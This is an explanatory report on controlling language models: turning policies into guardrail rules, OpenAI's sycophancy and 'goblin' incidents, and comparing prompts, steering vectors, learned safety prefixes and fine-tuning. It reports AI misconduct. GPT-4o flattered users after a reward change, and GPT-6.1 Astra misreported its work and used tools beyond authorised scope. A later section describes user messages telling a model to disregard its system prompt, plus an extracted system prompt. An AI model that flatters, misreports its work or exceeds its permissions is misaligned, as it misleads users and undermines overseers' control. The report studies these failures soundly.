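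Whether a test catches this fault depends on what it checks. Habib and colleagues used back-translation: software turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a language model checks whether the source states it. Together with a few simple checks, this found 26 of 31 real errors while sending only 10.5% of sentences to a person, but it missed three of the four errors that had dropped a condition. A rule that has lost its condition still resembles the source, so checking whether the source states it can miss the error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a coverage check to test whether the rules represent every requirement in the source. It takes less work to flag any passage that contains "except" or "unless" but produced a rule with no exceptions, and to write one permitted test case for each exception.

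**A rule can make a vague term too exact.** A program can't measure "nominal value", so a model may look for a number. It could easily find one in McDermott Will & Emery's *'Tis the Season for Giving*, which reports that in 2016 a US health inspector limited nominal gifts to $15 per item and $75 a year. But those limits come from a different law, which covers inducements to Medicare and Medicaid patients. A package of formula and other baby products could well cost more than $15, and the guardrail would then block the health department's own example.

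Back-translation should flag the $15, since the clause doesn't mention it, but no test can supply the right figure. The policy's authors have to choose one or leave the decision to a person. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns parts of the EU AI Act into 43 machine-checkable criteria, discloses every threshold so that others can dispute it. Disclosure keeps an engineer's guess from being mistaken for law, though the threshold may still be wrong.

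**Extracted rules can conflict.** HIPAA also lets a hospital use health information for its own "health care operations". If a hospital treats a mailing about an outside heart clinic as part of its operations, one extracted rule permits the mailing and another forbids it without authorisation. In the original text, the marketing clause takes priority because it applies "notwithstanding" the other provisions, but P2T's format has no field for priority. Its logic solver might also miss the conflict if one rule refers to "operations" and the other to "marketing", though a test case about the mailing would expose it.

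When rules conflict and the document doesn't rank them, only its authors can decide which one applies. This may come up fairly often. *SAGE* (2026) extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents and found contradictions in about 113 of them (2.9%). It also sent 28.6% of the rules to human review. Removing duplicates left 1,081 to review, which would take 36 hours at two minutes each. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) gave each of 405 rules from a model's specification a level of authority, which can help settle conflicts. It took the level directly from the document's labels for 398 of them.

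Even a long list of tests can't prove that rules translate a policy correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one that gives the same decision as the written policy in every situation the system can reach. It points out that nobody can check this directly, because the policy's wording is ambiguous.

### Rules in the prompt, or repairs afterwards

An organisation with a list of rules can put them in the prompt, check the finished answer against them, or do both. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, measured how much the check adds. They used IFEval, a public set of queries with instructions that a short program can verify, such as "answer with at least 50 words". They gave each of 538 queries ten such instructions, removed direct contradictions, and made versions with two, four, six and eight instructions.

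With the instructions given only in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, followed 88% of them when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Newer models would probably do better on such simple instructions. The 66% score also overstates compliance with the whole policy, because an answer that follows nine rules out of ten still breaks the policy. If failures were independent, about 1.6% of answers would follow all ten, though the real share is probably higher.

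Policy Guard is IBM's tool for repairing answers, and Agent Toolkit's *Policy Guard* describes five ways to use it. The table shows how many model calls each way adds to the original answer, assuming one call can check all the rules. In the table, v is the number of violations found.

| Repair strategy | Method | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Check once, then rewrite once | 2 |
| Iterative | Check, then repair one violation at a time | at least 1 + v |
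| Retry | Repeat the check and rewrite until nothing is flagged | about 2 per attempt |
| Best-of-N | Write N repaired versions, check each and keep the best | 10 when N is 5 |
| MapReduce | Check, repair each violation separately, then merge | 2 + v |

Best-of-N worked best, but with ten instructions it raised compliance only from 66% to 70%. Batch used the least computing, while MapReduce used much more for a small gain. Best-of-N also prevents streaming, because the software must finish and compare the versions first. In the earlier example of a 500-token answer, the user would wait nearly 11 seconds for the first word, plus the time for the checks, even if all five rewrites ran at once.

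Much of the problem was the checker, which was also Llama-3.3-70B and was right only 73% of the time. When Elder and colleagues used the exact programs to choose among the rewrites instead, compliance reached 75%, so the checker's errors had eliminated about half of the possible gain. Rules that ordinary code can check should therefore be checked with code.

Some failures came from the instructions themselves. Elder and colleagues call two instructions a soft conflict if a model can follow both but finds it hard, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. They gave the model each pair on its own several times and counted the answers that broke at least one of the two. For k instructions, the conflict score is

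S = (1/k) · Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of different instructions i and j,

where cᵢⱼ is the count for one pair. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, which they take as part of the reason why compliance falls. But each instruction belongs to more pairs in a longer list, so S equals k − 1 times the average count. That alone would raise 0.24 to 2.16. The score therefore shows that a longer list has more pairs that can clash, without showing that the typical pair clashes more.

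Comparing lists of the same length gives better evidence. With ten instructions, the correlation between conflict score and compliance was −0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in compliance. Soft conflicts seem to matter, but most of the variation has other causes. The score is still useful to someone adding an eleventh rule, because it can identify which existing rules the new one makes harder to follow.

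### The same policy in two languages

The instructions in Elder's test had exact answers, but many real policies depend on context. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) tested guardrails on questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered 30 scenarios in English and the same 30 in Farsi, giving 180 answers. Three guardrails then scored every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning. A researcher fluent in both languages also scored the answers.

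The English and Farsi policies meant the same thing, but switching between them changed Glider's score by at least two points on its 0-to-4 scale in 78 of the 180 cases (43%). It changed GPT-5-nano's pass-or-fail verdict in about 15%. GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the researcher failed none.

FlowJudge's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, changed by two points or more in only three cases. However, its average scores were about 0.4 to 1.2 points above the researcher's, so it may have been consistent mainly because it scored nearly everything high. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so chance could account for some of the changes. GPT-5-nano's figure is an average of three runs.

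The explanations were unreliable too. FlowJudge marked one answer as dangerous for discouraging medical help, although the answer did not do so. The guardrails also labeled legal information accurate, although they had no way to look it up.

Mozilla.ai then added tools such as web search to a guardrail. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that 35 conference participants compared judges with and without tools, and that the verdicts agreed 90% of the time. The result depended on the model, so it doesn't show that search is useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2 and hardly used the tools. In one case, a judge with tools found a factual error that the judge without them had missed, and lowered the verdict from pass to borderline.

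### Finding which part is at fault

When a guardrail gives a wrong verdict, the fault may lie in the policy, its translation into rules, or the checker. Each fault needs a different fix. For example, if a rule was mistranslated, a better checker will only apply the wrong rule more reliably.

A policy is bad if following it faithfully gives a result its writers don't want. In Mozilla.ai's example, a general safety policy would allow advice telling a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, which could expose the person to arrest or persecution. A translation is bad if the rule gives a different result from the prose, as the $15 limit would. A checker is bad if it misapplies a correct rule. Glider's score changes are probably an example, since the policy's meaning stayed the same.

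To find the source of an error in a disputed case, an organisation can ask the people who wrote the policy what result they want, then have one person apply the written policy by hand and another apply the extracted rule. If the written policy gives the wrong result, it needs changing. If only the extracted rule does, the error is in the translation. If both give the right result, the error is in the checker. This takes some staff time, but a few cases may be enough to reveal a pattern.

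People can make this comparison only if they can read the extracted rules. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a system built for Erste Bank in Austria that separates extraction from checking, partly for this reason. In each of five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 34 to 36 rules from 90 paragraphs of lending policy, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This is reassuring about omissions, but a model can misread a rule the same way in every run.

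The system then checked 11 real loan applications with 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from the lending rules that staff must declare. It flagged 11 of the 13, along with some that staff had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. The model identified one of the two missed exceptions but marked the application compliant because staff had already declared the exception. A clearer definition of "compliant" might have prevented this. The other miss was due to a fault in the application, which listed conditions from a previous loan without making clear whether they applied to the new one.

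## Two trained-in faults that OpenAI first met with a prompt

An organisation with a well-written policy, faithful rules and an accurate checker can still get bad results if the governed model itself has a fault. The quickest remedy is usually to add an instruction to the prompt. OpenAI tried this in April 2025, when ChatGPT began flattering its users, and again in 2026, when a coding model kept mentioning goblins. It later traced both faults to training and published its findings. The two incidents give some evidence of how far a prompt can control learned behaviour.

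### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety concern as well as an annoyance, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

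The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

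An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.5 + 0.4w. Training then favours the flattering answer when w exceeds about 0.43.

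OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also included work on memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

Before release, the model mostly did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares its results with the existing version's, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a good result on that measure was to be expected. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

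A better policy would not have helped much, because OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Training had made the model worse at following that rule, and nobody was measuring compliance with it.

### A prompt on Sunday, a rollback on Monday

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Users therefore got the new prompt a day or two before they all had the old model back.

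OpenAI took about two days to notice the fault, longer than it took to apply either remedy. Testing for flattery before release would have saved more time than changing the prompt even faster.

The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told it to be warm, honest and direct, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

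In its post-mortem, OpenAI blamed the combined changes to training and mentioned the system prompt only as a quick way to limit the damage. At first, the old prompt had seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had announced that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had now found an "antidote". After the post-mortem, Willison added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe didn't cause the fault, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

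If a model flatters less after someone rewrites its prompt, the old wording may have caused the flattery, or the new wording may be suppressing a habit the model learned in training. An investigator can test which by deleting the new wording without restoring the old. If the flattery returns, the old wording wasn't needed to produce it.

OpenAI treated prompts and training as complements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

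### A reward for nerdiness

The second fault was much less serious, but OpenAI investigated its origin in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

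One personality that users could choose for ChatGPT at the time was "Nerdy", which added a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who doesn't take weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

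The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of that gap, as could the tastes of people who choose a nerdy assistant. But OpenAI also found a cause in training. It had used a reward signal to teach the model the Nerdy style, and it compared how that signal scored different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers without them.

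OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to responses without the prompt, where mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, if mentions tripled from 2 to 6 per 100 responses with the prompt, they would have roughly tripled without it, say from 2 to 6 per 8,000. The habit could therefore be far more common in the Nerdy personality and still be growing everywhere.

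OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes a word more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the model learns the word again from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

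The strongest test would be to train a second model the same way but without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Still, the explanation is convincing, given the comparison of scores and the fact that the habit also grew outside the Nerdy prompt.

### An instruction against creatures

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, a black-box change that reduced mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66%, leaving the third that had never depended on the Nerdy prompt.

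OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI's employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt. The instruction is public because OpenAI publishes the code for one version of Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that it lists six creatures, from goblins to pigeons, and forbids the model to talk about them or any other animal unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The same sentence appears twice in the prompt.

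This rule is broader than the fault, because it also covers mentions of frogs, which OpenAI had found to be mostly legitimate. The exception should protect someone writing software for a zoo. But it relies on the model to decide what is relevant, and the same model's judgment about goblins had prompted the rule.

### What the prompts left in place

OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions and starts the agent with the rest, so anyone can check whether the goblins return without the instruction. OpenAI offered the command to people who want to "let the creatures run free", which implies that GPT-5.5 still has the habit.

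Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted a search of messages from agents that used GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a program separate from Codex. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in a single day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons", apparently for the instruction. One person's logs aren't enough to establish how common the habit was, but they illustrate that a developer prompt affects only the products that include it. Anyone else who builds on the same weights gets the same habit and has to notice it and write another instruction.

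The flattering version of GPT-4o would also have kept its tendency if OpenAI had relied on the new prompt alone. OpenAI's rollback removed that version from ChatGPT, so the prompt was needed to restrain it for only a day or two. The Codex instruction is needed for longer, because correcting the reward and the data for later models does not change the weights of GPT-5.5.

Both prompts were temporary measures that required very little computing. In the passages that Willison quotes, the new ChatGPT wording has 26 words and the old one 49, so the fix may have saved a little computing. The sentence about creatures has 25 words, or 50 with the repeat, which is trivial for an agent that reads whole files of code. Neither change involves a second model or a separate check, so any added delay must be tiny.

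Both changes were also easy to reverse, since OpenAI could have edited the wording again the next day if it had caused trouble. A rollback is less precise, and returning to the old GPT-4o presumably meant losing the update's work on memory and fresher data along with the flattery. For GPT-5.5, a rollback would hardly have helped, because the previous model had the goblin habit too.

Codex users can remove the sentence about creatures as easily as OpenAI can, because the instructions are in a file on their own computers. This is harmless for an instruction about goblins, but an operator who wants to restrain the user, as with the shop's refund limit, would have to keep the instructions where the user can't change them.

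### The missing measurements

OpenAI says that it changed ChatGPT's prompt to mitigate much of the harm and added the Codex instruction to mitigate the goblins, but it published no figures for how much either change helped, such as the rate of flattery or goblins with and without the new wording. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence that a prompt is effective against a trained-in fault, though they are good evidence that it is a quick and cheap response.

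Flattery would have been hard to measure in the time available. OpenAI had no release test for it, and no list of words separates flattery from deserved praise. The prompt change also removed the line about matching the user's vibe and added one against sycophancy, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which edit was responsible.

Goblins are much easier to test for, because a program can count them. Someone could give GPT-5.5 the same 2,000 coding tasks with and without the instruction. If about ten answers (one in 200) mentioned an irrelevant creature without the instruction and none did with it, that would be strong evidence that the instruction worked. Anyone who can run GPT-5.5 in Codex can do this test with the command OpenAI published.

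Such a count would still miss part of the problem, because the reward encouraged a playful style and goblins were one product of it. A model told not to mention creatures may express the same style in other whimsical words. A test of deeper behaviour would have to measure the style as well, which is difficult for some of the same reasons that measuring flattery is. Controlled experiments that compare prompts with further training better show how much a prompt can change.

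### A model that OpenAI held back

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly. Until then it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop launches. In September 2026 it held back a model partly because of deception. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

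Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

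Neither Beaumont nor IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports whether OpenAI considered releasing the model with a stricter prompt or more checks around it. Zeff reports only that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had "additional safeguards", but IANS describes this as a separate decision.

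OpenAI had explained its general approach on 1 September in *path to astra*, which discusses the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The company sets a very high standard for the model's own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. It describes safeguards that detect and contain the model's unauthorised actions as "a second layer of defense".

Under that approach, it makes sense to hold back a model that fails the first layer. A prompt would be an especially weak remedy for these two faults. An agent that exceeds its instructions may also ignore an instruction to stay within them, and a user who relies on the agent's own report may never find out. Software that blocks or records actions doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it protects only against actions that someone has thought to restrict or review.

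In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was therefore still a problem in a model that OpenAI considered fit for release. Because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the findings don't show how much it improved on the model that OpenAI had shelved.

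## Prompts, learned prefixes and weight changes compared

People usually assume that a prompt controls a model less precisely than a change to its internals does. The flattery and goblin incidents can't show whether this is true, but researchers have tested it by comparing how well prompts, further training and direct changes to a model's activations achieve the same target.

### Adding a vector to the activations

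Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves its weights alone. At a chosen layer, software replaces the activations h with

h + α · v,

where v is a list of numbers called a steering vector and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to average the model's activations over texts that contain some concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. A positive α makes the concept more likely to appear and a negative one makes it less likely. This makes it a white-box method.

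*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights, and covered 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A typical concept was "terms related to apple trees", which the model had to work into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. Such prompts averaged 93 tokens in a later test on the same benchmark, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

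A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), whether it addressed the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the scores is 0. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent essay on apple trees that ignores the question gets nothing.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
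|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through small learned transformations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through one learned vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, as described above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a direction found by a separate network | 0.165 |

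Prompting scored highest, contrary to the usual assumption. Its lead came almost entirely from the larger model, where it averaged 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored about 0.71. Prompting probably gained so much from size because larger models are generally better at following instructions. Full fine-tuning's place in the table understates its performance because Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model. A simple vector strong enough to introduce the concept also tended to stop the model from answering the question.

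### Later methods that caught up

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the sparse autoencoder's weak score on Gemma-2-9B simply by choosing directions according to their effect on the model's output. Even tripled, the score would be below 0.6, compared with 1.07 for prompting.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so that adding the vector favoured the answer with the concept and removing its direction favoured the other. This raised the score of a single vector to 0.892 at one layer of the 9B model. On a 27B model, the vector scored 1.269 and prompting 1.547, so prompting was still ahead, though the gap had narrowed.

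Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, outperformed prompting with a steering method that imitates it. A prompt also changes the model's activations, and they found that these changes are large at some tokens and very small at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token. Their method, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer at each token and does so at every layer. It scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting at the same layer setting. In a closely related theoretical result, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds that, under simplifying assumptions, changing one token's activations can affect part of the network exactly as an extra prompt token would.

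Which method works best also depends on what is being controlled. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Heyman and Vandeputte found that Gemma-2-9B followed rules about the format of an answer 85.7% of the time when prompted and 71.9% with their best steering method. This is partly because a prompt can specify an exact number, such as three sections, while a vector trained on the general idea of "several sections" cannot. Using a prompt and a vector together raised compliance to 93.1%.

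AxBench's score leaves out most side effects, such as lost knowledge or more bias. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures these and other side effects for 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The table gives some of the results for the 2B model. The first three columns are changes on the 0-to-2 scales, and the last is the share of the overall gain that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

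| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR introduced the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but its answers lost more than four times as much relevance. With eleven side effects weighted equally, no steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage. An operator who needs a very strong effect may accept that damage, and steering has the advantage of adjustable strength. For most policies, a prompt seems more precise because it changes less of what the operator wants to keep.

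### Forbidding something when the user objects

Responsible-AI policies forbid things more often than they require them. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested how well each method avoids a concept by reversing the concept score, so that an answer scored well if it left the concept out. Prompting again did better than the vector, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model.

They then tested whether user messages could undo the rules. They chose 20 rules that a program could check, and wrote messages telling the model to disregard its system prompt. On the 27B model, the prompt scored only 0.275, while the vector scored 0.734. On a 12B model, they scored 0.427 and 0.870. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message made results worse under this attack, but helped against another that filled the conversation with examples of rule-breaking.

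The prompt did worst on the largest model, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to its skill at following instructions, including the attacker's. The system prompt in these tests was simply text next to the user's, so models trained thoroughly on which instructions take priority might resist better. Still, the best argument for an inside method in these experiments is that a user can't contradict a vector as they can a sentence in the prompt. That argument applies equally to an output classifier, which also works outside the conversation and needs no access to the model's internals.

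### A safety patch made of fifty learned vectors

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tests a method between a prompt and a weight change. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers put 50 extra embeddings in front of the user's and trained only those. In Llama-2-7B each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 205,000, or 0.003% of the model's size. The learned embeddings don't have to match any real word, so they can represent things that no written prompt could.

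The aim is to make a flawed model answer like a safer one that already exists:

1. The patch starts as the embeddings of a plain instruction, such as "Generate safe responses".
2. The safer model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the patch until the flawed model, with its weights fixed, tends to give the same answers.
3. Software pairs a safe answer from the safer model with a bad one from the flawed model, and drops pairs where the difference is small or the "safe" answer isn't safe enough.
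4. Training adjusts the patch again to favour the safe answer in each pair.

The last step minimises −log σ(β · r), where β is a constant, here 0.1, and

r = log [p₊(s) / p(s)] − log [p₊(b) / p(b)].

Here s is the safe answer, b is the bad one, p is the probability that the model gives an answer without the patch, and p₊ is the probability with it. The patch can increase r by making the safe answer more likely or the bad one less likely. Step 4 alone reduced toxicity but damaged fluency, and step 2 alone left toxicity almost unchanged.

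The researchers made separate patches for toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. The table shows one model for each.

| Test | No patch | Short safety prompt | Patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: prompts with a toxic reply in 25 tries | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Vicuna-7B: sentences with gendered words | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B: unsafe replies to 320 harmful requests | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

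The patch came close to the safer model and easily beat the prompt. This doesn't contradict AxBench, because the prompts here were single short sentences such as "Generate safe responses". The models in the toxicity test had also been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. A careful prompt on a modern assistant would be much harder to beat.

The exact toxicity figures are also uncertain. The share of prompts that drew a toxic reply from the patched Llama-2-7B is 12.5%, 18.3% or 43%, depending on the table in the paper. The 18.3% comes from five tries per prompt and the 12.5% from 25, although more tries should raise the share. All three figures are still far below the unpatched model's 92% or more.

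A patched model can score zero in the table and still give poor answers. Arif and colleagues print two replies from the patched Vicuna-7B, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting. Both describe someone "very social and outgoing" who enjoys travelling, in nearly identical words. The patch avoided gendered words partly by making the model give a stock description. The test of harmful requests did not measure how often the patched model refused harmless ones. After the toxicity patch, scores on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by at most 0.6 points for both Llama models, but by 5.4 points for a third model, Aya-23.

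On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut toxicity by 69%, slightly less than the 73% achieved by fine-tuning with LoRA. The patch added 2.5% to the time per answer, while LoRA added 24%. But Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that an operator can merge LoRA's matrices into the weights, after which they add no delay. The 24% therefore matters mainly to someone who has to switch between several sets of matrices on one model. The patch has a clearer advantage in size, at 4.7 megabytes compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model.

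The patch requires only black-box access to the safer model, which just has to supply text. A rented model will do, and it can belong to a different model family. The governed model's weights don't change, but training the patch requires backpropagating through its whole network, and whoever runs the model must be able to insert vectors in place of words. An ordinary API accepts only text, so a customer couldn't add a patch without help from the company that hosts the model, though that company could offer patches to its customers.

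### Several policies at once

An organisation rarely has only one rule. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many a model can follow. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing words with other words. A program checked 642,430 replacements. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. If a task used each of 38 rules once and the errors were independent, only 14% of the answers would be entirely correct.

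Newer models can manage longer lists, and following a written policy differs from swapping words, but other experiments show the same decline. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, whatever the format. Kutomanov also cites more encouraging work by Mittal, who gave models a difficult task to do alongside their instructions. Compliance fell for most instructions but hardly at all for prohibitions, which make up most of many policies.

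Measured compliance depends heavily on how researchers check it. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that, with ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7% of answers as following all of them, while a program passed 21.3%. AxBench also used a judge model, which could have inflated its scores, but this would change the ranking only if it inflated some methods' scores more than others.

Learned patches also interfere with one another, and more severely. Arif and colleagues trained a patch on Llama-2-7B against toxicity, then trained it further against bias while mixing in some of the earlier examples. The share of prompts with a toxic reply rose from 43% to 58%, and to 85% after a third round of training on harmful requests. Joining separately trained patches end to end gave 93%, and averaging their learned values gave 99%, which is no real protection. These results don't support the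 paper's conclusion that joining patches end to end works for several risks.

Such problems are at least easier to find in a prompt, because someone can delete one sentence and test the rest. Nobody can tell which of the patch's 205,000 numbers protects against toxicity.

### Cost, speed and access

The table compares the methods using the figures from these experiments. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor.

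| | Prompt | Steering vector | Learned prefix | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | A few minutes of writing | 144 examples per concept in AxBench, and usually some training | About 1,100 examples and 1.7 GPU-hours, if a safer model exists | From 2.3 GPU-hours for LoRA to about 96 for the safer Llama-2 |
| Cost per call | About 93 extra tokens | Almost none | 2.5% more time | None once merged |
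| Speed of change | Minutes | Hours | Hours | Hours to days |
| Precision | Good, and can include exact numbers | Adjustable strength, but poor with exact numbers | Close to the safer model on one risk | Slightly better than the prefix on toxicity |
| Side effects | Smallest in the Gemma tests | Grow with strength | Stock answers; weakens earlier patches | Less relevant answers |
| Access needed | Text only | Activations during use | Whole network to train, input embeddings to run | Weights |

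These times exclude testing. A prompt adds a small cost to each call. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, adding 93 tokens to each of a million calls costs $93.

A company that rents a model can usually only prompt it, but loses little by this when controlling a visible trait such as tone, subject or format. A company that runs its own model should probably start with a prompt too. It has good reason to add a vector or fine-tune if its users try to override the prompt, or if a long list of rules has begun to lower compliance.

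### What steering leaves in place

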